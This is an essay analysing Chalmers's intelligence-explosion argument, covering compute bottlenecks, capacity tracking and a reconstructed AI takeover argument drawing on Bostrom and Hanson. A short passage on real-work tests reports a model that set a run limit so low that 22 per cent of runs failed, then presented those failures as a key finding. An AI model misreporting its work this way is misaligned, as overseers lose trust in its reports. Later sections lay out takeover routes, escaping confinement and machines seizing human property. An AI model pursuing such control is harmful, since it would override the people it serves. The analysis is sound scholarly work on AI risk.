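Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" because resources such as energy are limited. But he thinks that energy, financial resources and social resources will probably last for many generations of AI+.

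A lack of money has not prevented the early steps. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. But that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on the future supply of compute. They also model a feedback loop that could loosen these limits, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute.

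Thorstad is less optimistic, citing the expected end of Moore's law. Engineers have packed more and more transistors onto each chip, but the chips now need so much energy that they risk overheating. A new factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects become a problem at smaller sizes. Thorstad expects every path to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. People may find ways around some of them, but growth will slow in the meantime and perhaps afterwards.

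Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks human intelligence is probably nowhere near them. The evidence about transistors doesn't show otherwise, because it concerns only one way of improving AI, and better algorithms are another. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithms may also be approaching the best achievable performance, as Thorstad could reply, but a 700-fold gain in seven years gives little sign of it so far.

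### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies even far from any physical limit. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and nothing can shorten 10 of them. Doing the rest ten times faster reduces the total to 19 days, and doing it a hundred times faster reduces it to about 11. The total can never fall below 10 days, so the project can never go more than ten times faster. Thorstad's examples of slow steps include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity.

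This objection is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence within days of AI+, but much weaker against Chalmers. If a new generation of AI took people ten years to build, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to one year. The 49 generations in the earlier example would then take 49 years, which still fits Chalmers's "within decades". A bottleneck would be more damaging if the slow step took longer in every generation, or if it limited how good the next system could be as well as how soon it arrived. A shortage of compute might do both.

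### Can research labour replace compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. A large automated workforce might choose its experiments carefully enough to need far fewer of them, or it might spend most of its time waiting for machines, however capable its researchers were.

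Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits research. If σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

Whitfill and Wu take the growth law described earlier, in which λ measures the contribution of extra research effort and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. They split research effort into labour and compute. They then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of compute stays fixed. Translated into the earlier notation, their results are:

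- If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when λ is greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ has to exceed β by a larger margin, because labour accounts for only part of research effort.
- If σ is below 1, there is an explosion only if β is negative, which means that ideas become *easier* to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. So whether AI could cause an explosion depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

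To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If compute can replace researchers, a company trying to keep costs down should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of this increase gives an estimate of σ.

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to compute prices, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

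But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these experiments as the input, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion from better software alone would be very unlikely.

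They repeated both estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating compute prices.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, on the side where compute holds back research, so Whitfill and Wu aren't quite right to describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it doesn't show that labour and compute are complements, but it does show that the more optimistic result depends on how one prices compute.

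The low estimates have a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Neither figure seems reliable enough to decide the matter.

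It would help to know how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, but an advantage that grew as AI improved might. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better, but warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models. If more intelligent systems extrapolate better, intelligence can replace some compute.

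Even if the low estimates are right, progress need not stop. If research effort never rises above its present level, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year, software quality would still increase a hundredfold in about 22 years. Progress could therefore be substantial within Chalmers's time frame without accelerating, although a hundredfold increase in software quality is not a hundredfold increase in intelligence.

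### Newer estimates

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, though it has recently been rising. Passing the 15 per cent threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because a shortage of labour, compute or data could later weaken the feedback.

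In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress accelerates in this way 49 per cent of the time, with compute and human labour held fixed. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raise.

The model is more useful for judging Thorstad's tenfold limit, which assumes that extra work on nine-tenths of a process can't make up for any of the remaining tenth. The model lets research tasks partly replace one another, with an elasticity of 0.61. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks with unlimited compute while people do the rest, the model's formula implies that research output could rise to about 370 times what the people could produce alone. With an elasticity of 0, the formula gives Thorstad's figure of ten. The severity of a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how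 far other work can compensate for it, and Chan and colleagues say data on this are lacking.

### A shortage or a missing capacity?

Suppose AI+ systems stall for lack of compute. As with the electricity shortage discussed earlier, this is a situational defeater if they still have the capacity to build successors. Otherwise, it refutes the amplification premise.

One way to tell a situational defeater from a counterexample to the proportionality thesis is to imagine two designers, one more intelligent than the other, with the same small supply of compute. They produce equally good successors because neither can run enough experiments. If both had ten times as much compute and the more intelligent one then produced a better successor, it had the greater capacity all along but lacked the compute to use it. If the successors would be equally good however much compute the designers had, the thesis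 is false.

Complementarity between intelligence and compute by itself suggests a shortage of compute. More of one complement makes the other more valuable, so extra intelligence should help most when compute is abundant. Even Whitfill and Wu's low estimates would therefore count against a forecast of superintelligence without refuting Chalmers's argument, as long as a civilisation could in principle obtain the compute.

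Whether a growing need for compute is a situational defeater depends on how quickly the need grows. If each generation needed 10 per cent more compute than the one before, the requirement after 49 generations would be about 107 times its starting level, which a civilisation might well manage. If the requirement doubled each time, it would be about 560 trillion times its starting level. Footnote 10 requires only "reasonably favourable circumstances", and a supply that large goes far beyond them. At that rate, the systems would lack the capacity to continue, and the premise would be false.

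## How to get from growing intelligence to growing power

The argument so far treats intelligence as one quantity that every system has more or less of. Many psychologists accept something like this for people, because scores on different mental tests correlate with a common factor called g. Others deny that intelligence is a single ability, or doubt that correlations found in people will also hold in machines. Chalmers answers them in section 3 of the 2010 paper by replacing intelligence in the argument with particular cognitive capacities, such as programming ability, that we can compare between systems.

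This version also shows a step that is easy to miss when the argument is stated in terms of "intelligence". Machines could become far better at programming without becoming better at diplomacy or war, so the argument needs a separate premise to link them.

### G, H and tracking

Chalmers starts by defining a parameter, which gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. The parameter G measures the capacity that amplifies itself, and H measures a capacity we care about.

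- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10 per cent more G then has at least 10 per cent more H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level y, there is a level x such that all systems with G above x have H above y. Enough G then brings any amount of H, however slowly. (Chalmers adds that this must not hold merely because no system has that much G.)
- G′(a) is the highest value of G that system a can give to a system it creates.
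- A system is downstream from a if a chain of creators and creations leads from a to it, with G rising at every step.
- G is self-amplifying relative to a if G′(a) > G(a) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from a.

For example, suppose a programmer has a G of 100 and can at best write a program with a G of 110. If G is self-amplifying, that program can write one with a G of at least 121, which can write one with a G of at least 133.

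The argument now has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far above human levels.

To prove this, let AI0 be us. By premise 1, G′(AI0) > G(AI0), so we can create a system AI1 with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI1)/G(AI0), which is greater than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI1) ≥ δ·G′(AI0). We can create AI1, so G′(AI0) is at least G(AI1), and therefore G′(AI1) ≥ δ·G(AI1). So AI1 can create an AI2 with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the reasoning gives G(AIn) ≥ δⁿ·G(AI0), which passes every finite level as n grows. If each system uses its capacity, G explodes, and by premise 2 so does H, because any level of H we choose comes with a high enough G.

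The proof works if we count as downstream from ourselves, because its first step compares AI1 with us. Premise 2 is new, but Premise 1 includes a version of the proportionality thesis, so all the doubts about diminishing returns apply to it.

### How many generations it takes

Both premises need to hold only until H has risen far enough. Suppose a hundredfold rise in H is enough and requires a thousandfold rise in G. The number of generations needed is then the logarithm of 1,000 to the base δ, rounded up. That is 73 generations if each one raises G by 10 per cent, and 18 if each raises it by 50 per cent.

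The thousandfold figure is only Chalmers's example. The table compares it with other ways H might depend on G, with both starting at 1.

| How H depends on G | Rise in G needed for a hundredfold rise in H | Generations at 10% | Generations at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 times | 49 | 12 |
| Chalmers's example | 1,000 times | 73 | 18 |
| As the square root of G | 10,000 times | 97 | 23 |
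| One more unit for each tenfold rise in G | 10⁹⁹ times | 2,392 | 563 |
| Levels off below 100 | no rise is enough | never | never |

Loose tracking fails in the last row but holds in the logarithmic case above it, where H rises without limit. At three months per generation, Chalmers's example with 10 per cent steps takes about 18 years, while the logarithmic case takes about 600. G would also have to keep amplifying itself for 2,392 generations in the logarithmic case, far more than the hundred or so that Chalmers has in mind. Loose tracking is therefore enough for his conclusion here, which has no time limit, but the original argument's "within decades" needs H to rise a good deal faster with G than premise 2 requires.

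### Where power comes in

Chalmers lists some capacities whose explosion would matter to us, including doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. He thinks many or most of them don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they correlate with something that does. He says it is "a substantive question" whether any given capacity has such a correlation. He finds it more plausible for science than for happiness, but he doesn't say how plausible it is for taking over the world.

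Power therefore enters the argument only through premise 2. Someone who expects a correlation obstacle could accept that machines will become vastly better at programming, and that no defeater will stop them, but still deny that they will become powerful. The original argument has the same gap, though it's harder to see because intelligence is both G and H. A reader who pictures a superintelligence as brilliant at everything has already assumed that the correlations hold.

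Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make any explosion "an interesting one", but he offers little direct argument for this. Pigliucci complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers, in his talk, left critics to prove him wrong instead of giving positive reasons for his claims. That complaint is unfair to most of the published paper, but it is partly justified here.

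Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that human intelligence correlates with power and economic success, which is some evidence that growing intelligence leads to growing power. But people have similar brains and bodies, and most of them learn to talk, bargain and get along with others whatever else they study. A company can train a machine on one skill and almost entirely neglect another, so the human correlation may be a poor guide to machines.

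Power also fits the definitions awkwardly. A parameter assigns a number to a system on its own, but whether a system can take over the world depends on its rivals. If ten machines all became a thousand times better at strategy, perhaps none would be any closer to controlling the others. It seems best to let H stand for strategic skill, which doesn't depend on a system's rivals. The proof then doesn't cover the further step from great skill to control.

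### Two ways to need less

Premise 2 covers every system downstream from us, and Chalmers points out that the argument can manage with less.

One option is to restrict the argument to a single type of system. Suppose that programming ability brings strategic skill in machines that learn from a wide range of human writing, but not in machines that learn only from code. Premise 2 is then false of machines in general, but the argument still works for the first type, provided that we can build such a machine and that its programming ability goes along with a proportionate ability to create better machines *of the same type*.

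This makes the premise much easier to believe, since one suitable type is enough. But the builders may prefer another type, perhaps because it is cheaper or because they don't want machines that are good at strategy. Chalmers counts a failure to create systems with more H as a failure to use a capacity, so this would be a motivational defeater. The restriction therefore also makes the condition "absent defeaters" harder to meet.

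The other option is to let G track H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H. Chalmers's example is happiness. A better designer has no obvious reason to be happier, but may well be better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then explode too, either in the main line of descent or in "a line of offshoots", provided the designers choose to create happy systems.

This could matter a great deal for power, because a machine with superb design skills and no strategic sense might still be able to build a master strategist, much as the programmers of a chess engine can lose to it. Chalmers thinks design ability will plausibly correlate more strongly with H′ than with H. That seems right where a designer can tell good results from bad ones. Chess programmers can check whether their engine wins, but it is much harder to check whether a fifty-year plan for dominating the world is good, so design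 skill may be less helpful there.

This option also changes who would have the power, because the strategist would have the dangerous skill and its designer might have no more of it than before. Somebody would have to want the strategist to exist. If Salib is right that machines will fear capable successors, they should be especially reluctant to build one that could take over the world.

Chalmers allows a further variation in which G and H amplify each other, so that neither has to amplify itself alone. This might suit some kinds of power well. For example, a system that was good at acquiring money and chips could use them to build better successors, which could acquire still more.

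### Dennett's worry about measurement

The argument still needs a measure when G and H replace intelligence, so Dennett's worry about human-centred measures still applies. *The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) treats Chalmers's paper largely as a cleverly constructed mystery story, and this worry is the only concrete objection Chalmers finds in it. His main reply is that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about. He also thinks that the argument may work with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to deny any of the premises.

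The reply works better for H than for G. H is by definition a capacity we care about, so it is fine for H to be centred on humans. But G has to be whatever makes systems better at designing systems, and that doesn't depend on our interests. If we measured G with a human IQ test, a machine might learn to score higher without becoming a better designer, and Premise 1 would then be false for that measure.

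The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in comments published on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He defends g as a way to study differences between people, but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". Chalmers concedes much of this in the 2010 paper, saying it is far from trivial that measures that correlate with certain capacities in humans will also do so in machines. Dennett's worry is therefore a good reason not to use a test designed for people as evidence for premise 1, though it doesn't refute the argument.

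### Hutter on what would explode

Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but thinks it avoids the question of what intelligence is. Without an answer, he says, we don't know what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

Hutter illustrates the problem with a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. For people outside, the activity soon becomes too fast to follow. Eventually they may not be able to tell it from random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside experiences one.

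Chalmers is more inclined to think that both the inhabitants and people outside would notice something. The inhabitants could probably compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Who notices may not matter much for power. Hutter himself points out that if the society kept converting more matter into computers, people outside would soon have to compete with it for resources. The society would then gain power even if no individual mind became more intelligent.

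Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version of this definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit on this scale, which seems to rule out an explosion.

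How much a program's skill seems to grow can depend on how we measure it. A perfect strategy for noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and nothing can play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of every game is not feasible, so programs can only keep getting closer. Suppose that perfect play scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99, a gain of 10 per cent. If we instead measure skill by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same improvement takes the program from 10 to 100, and perfect play is infinitely far away. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess and doubts that the infinity on the other scale would be a real explosion.

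This matters for premise 2 because both scales rank the programs in the same order, so both measure the same capacity by Chalmers's definition. Loose tracking fails if H is the score between 0 and 1, since no system can have an H above 1, but it may hold on the other scale. Chalmers suggests that we might also require the numbers to match degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", but it is hard to say what that sense would be for strategic skill.

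Perhaps the shape of the scale matters less for power than for other capacities. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to the ceiling, a tiny advantage could decide who survives or gains power, as split seconds decide a race. He admits that the analogy is weak. Still, if he is right, a very small gain in intelligence could give a system an enormous gain in power. We would need to know how much skill is enough to win, which neither scale measures.

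### How capacities go together in current systems

AI systems in 2026 give some evidence about whether capacities rise together. The research group Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Such an index is useful only to the extent that models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on others.

The separate scores for different fields show how far this holds. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures for two leading models:

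| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

The model with the higher general score has the lower score in software engineering, but gaps of two or three points may mean little. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for an earlier model, o3, is about three points wide, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later put Fable 5.1 at 166. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering is harder to dismiss. Six points are about five months of progress at the general index's usual pace. The difference is real but small compared with the progress since 2024.

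*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, using 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper calls it bad at software engineering. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, so the best all-round system isn't necessarily the one with the most G.

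Models that score well on benchmarks don't always do as well at real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

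Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models on such tasks, including the two that top the general index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Two models that tied on the general index but differed widely at real work would be consistent with both strict and loose tracking. Strict tracking compares systems only when one has more G than the other, and loose tracking requires only that enough G eventually brings any given level of H. The software engineering scores come closer to a counterexample. If the general index stands for G, and we take the small differences at face value, GPT-6 Astra has more G than Fable 5.1 but less H. That would violate strict tracking, but premise 2 requires only loose tracking.

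Progress across several generations is therefore more relevant than a comparison of two rivals, and here the evidence is more favourable to Chalmers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system managed 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8 per cent. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The projects include architecture, animation and audio work, which are very different from programming. Ability at open-ended work has clearly risen along with benchmark scores, even if it lags behind them.

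Companies improve many skills at once by buying more computing power and training on many kinds of tasks, and better software around the models accounts for some of the gains on freelance projects. If programming and graphic design improve because a company pays for both, their scores will rise together without either skill helping the other. Tracking is only a correlation, so it can still hold for present systems, but it becomes a less reliable guide to later generations, whose designers might care about programming and not graphic design.

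The evidence about strategic skill is weaker. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. This suggests that models are getting better at planning under uncertainty, along with other skills. But *Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game with fixed rules, and a player who loses can start again. Anyone trying to take over the world would face opponents who adapt, and would probably get only one attempt.

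Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though well behind them in parts of many tasks. Mollick's standard explicitly excludes dealing with other people and the physical world. Both are large parts of gaining power, so even a system that fully met the standard might be poor at gaining power.

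None of these results show what happens far above the human level. The models' present weakness at open-ended judgement doesn't rule out strategic skill later, because loose tracking allows a long delay. Their rapid improvement at a card game also doesn't show that strategic skill will keep rising for another 73 generations. The results also measure what the models can do themselves, not what they can build. To test the version of the argument that relies on H′, researchers could ask successive generations of models to train a specialised system for negotiation or war games, and see whether these systems improved even when the models that trained them remained poor strategists.

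## How much power the argument gives a superintelligence

Chalmers concludes that superintelligent machines (AI++) will exist, absent defeaters, but this conclusion includes no claim about power. Elsewhere in the 2010 paper, he writes that AI++ "will have an enormous impact on the world", and he expects disaster if a powerful system has the wrong values. These remarks go beyond the argument, because someone could accept every premise and still doubt that a superintelligence would control anything.

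### Which claims the premises support

The table lists the main things that Chalmers says about power in 2010 and 2012, and what each one depends on.

| What Chalmers says | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Machines will become far better than people at designing intelligent machines | The premises alone, absent defeaters |
| Skill at making weapons or taking over the world could explode | The premises, if design ability tracks these skills |
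| Superintelligent systems that shared our values could presumably make the world accord with them | Tracking, and enough power to overcome anyone who objected |
| AI++ would have an enormous impact on the world | A separate assumption about what AI++ would do, or what people would do with it |
| What happens may depend largely on what an AI++ values | A separate assumption that an AI++ would get its way |
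| A powerful system with the wrong values would bring disaster | A separate claim, which takes the system's power for granted |
| A much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey human law | A separate claim, which also takes the power for granted |
| AI+ systems would differ enormously from humans in power | A separate assumption, probably about speed |

The premises guarantee one kind of power, the ability to design intelligent machines, because that ability amplifies itself. It would be very valuable to anyone who could use it. But a superintelligence with this ability may still run on computers that other people own and can switch off.

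Chalmers also thinks that people almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence that wanted to escape. This claim depends on tracking too, because the machine would have to be good at understanding and persuading people.

It is much easier to believe that a superintelligence would have an enormous impact than that it would have control. For example, a superintelligence that only answered questions for a health ministry could transform medicine, while the ministry still decided what to ask and which answers to act on. Chalmers accepts that such a system might pose fewer risks in responsible hands. But he doubts that the arrangement would last, because he thinks people will probably eventually build machines with a fuller range of human abilities, if only by emulating brains.

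The claim that outcomes may depend largely on what an AI++ values is about control, because it holds only if the system usually gets its way. For example, if the first systems value scientific progress and pass this value on, Chalmers expects a great deal of it, given their successors' abilities. That seems reasonable, since few people would try to stop scientific progress. The reasoning would be much weaker for a goal that most people opposed, because success would also depend on how well they could resist.

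Chalmers's most surprising claim about power is in his 2012 reply, which refers to "enormous differences in power between AI+ systems and humans". By his own definition, an AI+ need only be slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and the most intelligent people alive don't run the world. He may be thinking of speed, because in 2010 he expected artificial systems to work enormously faster than people. Thousands of fast copies of an AI+ might well be powerful. But speed doesn't count as intelligence in his argument, so this power would have to come from something the premises leave out.

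### Hanson's case for law

The remark about human law is a reply to Hanson. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit thought it very important to give future robots the right values. Hanson's main argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009) is that they had missed a more important question, whether robots and people would share a law that kept the peace between them.

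Hanson compares living alongside intelligent machines to choosing a new country. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they wanted and not fear robbery, rather than study a survey of the inhabitants' values. He argues that people and machines can both gain by trading as long as the machines are not vastly more capable. Later, when people have few skills to sell, they will be like pensioners who retire abroad and mainly need the locals to respect their property. In a rich enough world, even a small share of the wealth would pay for a comfortable life.

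This plan works only if the machines use the same law among themselves as they use with people. The post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that creatures able to take people's property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, were greater than the value of anything people might produce with it. Suppose some land is worth 100 to a machine and its human owners can produce only 5 with it. The machine then gains by stealing it unless the theft costs more than 95. As machines improve, what the owners can produce matters less and less, so their safety comes to depend almost entirely on the cost of theft. A shared law could keep that cost high, because other machines would punish the thief to protect their own property.

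Chalmers objects in a footnote that a much more powerful system with sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Hanson's later paper for the symposium suggests contracts in which an older generation, in this case humans, pays a younger one to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replies that humans may not have enough to offer. He adds that even similar values might not be enough to protect humans, citing the history of invading and indigenous societies.

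The comparison with ants is a little unfair to Hanson. Ants have never owned anything under human law, whereas the first advanced machines will appear in a legal system where humans already own property. The comparison with invaders is much harder to answer. Settlers often had strict property laws among themselves and took other people's land anyway, so a law can protect members of a group from each other without protecting outsiders. Hanson's argument depends on it being hard for machines to treat human owners differently from machine owners. It might help if people and machines lived intermingled and used the same institutions, so that many natural alliances included both, as Hanson recommends in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which restates the case.

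Values may still matter more than Hanson allows. A commenter on *Prefer law to values* pointed out that if engineers can make machines value obeying the law, it is hard to see why they would not give the machines other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that people would in principle be far better off with machines that wanted them to get what they want than with machines that only traded with them. Hanson's approach looks most useful as insurance in case engineers try to instil such values and only partly succeed.

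Another commenter on Hanson's post thought that fair law would fail under a single dominant power but might survive if many AIs competed and kept each other in check. The real disagreement seems to be about how power would be distributed. Chalmers is probably right that a machine far stronger than everyone else combined would have little reason to obey the law, but if power is widely spread, each machine may need the law for its own protection. We can't infer from the argument for AI++ which of these situations to expect.

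### Why "absent defeaters" doesn't cover a takeover

Chalmers's defeaters concern only the creation of intelligent systems, so they don't include things that would stop such a system from taking over the world. Suppose that engineers build an AI++ in 2150, and that no war, ban or shortage interferes. The machine tries to seize control, but an alliance of governments and other machines cuts off its electricity. Chalmers's conclusion is still true, because the AI++ exists, and the alliance is not a defeater in his sense, because it stopped only the takeover. Someone who says that AI++ will take over the world "absent defeaters" therefore hasn't ruled out this kind of opposition.

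The two acts also differ in how far success depends on other people. Designing a better machine doesn't require outdoing rival designers, but gaining control requires overcoming whoever resists.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has terms for winning this contest. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a technological lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2015). A "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Chalmers uses neither term in his 2010 paper or his 2012 reply, and he never argues, even in other words, that one system would get far enough ahead of all the others to control them. He even suggests that other AI+ systems might keep a later one in check.

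### A takeover argument in the same form

We can reconstruct what a takeover argument would have to add, though neither Chalmers nor Bostrom puts it this way.

1. Chalmers's conclusion: there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).
2. Strategy premise: if there is AI++, some AI++ will have strategic skills far above the human level.
3. Advantage premise: if some AI++ has such skills, then at some point one system, or a group that acts as one, will be able to take control of the world despite everyone who would oppose it.
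4. Takeover conclusion: a system will take control of the world (absent defeaters and takeover defeaters).

The step to the takeover conclusion applies the principle in Chalmers's tenth footnote to a different act, taking control. A takeover defeater is then anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to take control. It could be motivational, if the machine doesn't care about control, prefers to bargain or has values that forbid a takeover. It could also be situational, such as a solar storm that wrecks the machine's computers before it acts.

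This list leaves out human resistance, although Chalmers counts active prevention as a defeater. He can do so without making his conclusion trivial, because people could build a better machine in a world where nobody objected. But almost any attempt to take over the world would meet resistance. If resistance counted as a defeater for takeover, the conclusion would be that a machine will take over unless somebody stops it, which is nearly trivial. The advantage premise therefore has to hold despite opposition, which makes it a much bolder claim than anything in the 2010 argument.

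The strategy premise would fail if machines became superb programmers but poor strategists, which is the correlation obstacle again. Even if the strategy premise were true, the advantage premise could fail if several rival systems had similar skills, if defence were much easier than attack, or if control required something that skill alone couldn't supply quickly, such as a large number of robots.

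The invented probabilities from the discussion of defeaters show how much these additions matter. They gave a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives. Now suppose that the strategy premise has a probability of 0.8, the advantage premise 0.5 and the absence of takeover defeaters 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. The chance of a takeover by this route is:

0.40 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08

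If the advantage premise is given a probability of 0.9, the result would be about 14 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of the total danger, because a large number of AI+ systems, or a government that used them, might seize power without any AI++. Chalmers's argument doesn't cover the likelihood of those routes.

### What Bostrom added

According to Thorstad's summary, Bostrom addressed each of the missing steps in 2014. He attributed a range of "cognitive superpowers" to a superintelligence, which correspond to the strategy premise. He also argued that one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which corresponds to the advantage premise. He added two theses about the goals of intelligent systems to address what a superintelligence would want to do with its position.

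Benthall lists six superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Chalmers's premises come close to guaranteeing only the first. The other five follow only if they improve along with skill at designing machines, and their usefulness for taking over the world doesn't show that they do.

Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage relies heavily on intelligence growing quickly. Thorstad reports that Bostrom thinks superintelligence will most likely emerge either within minutes, hours or days, or within months or years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. A project that started slightly earlier than its rivals might then be far ahead before they could respond.

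The leader's advantage depends on whether growth accelerates, not just on how fast it is. Suppose that two projects improve in the same way and that one is six months behind the other. If each gains 10 per cent every three months, the leader is always two generations ahead and 1.21 times as intelligent as its rival. When the leader reaches 100 times the starting level, its rival is already at about 83 times. Now suppose instead that intelligence follows a simple curve that reaches infinity at 18 months.

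| Months since the leader started | Leader's lead with steady growth | Leader's lead with growth to infinity at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.21 times | 1.67 times |
| 17 | 1.21 times | 7 times |
| 17.9 | 1.21 times | 61 times |

Chalmers's amplification premise requires only steady growth, so it doesn't imply that the leading machine's advantage over a rival will grow. Benthall thinks Bostrom is implicitly committed to the claim that a system with exponentially growing intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. But exponential growth doesn't guarantee that advantage if the intelligence of the system's rivals is growing exponentially too.

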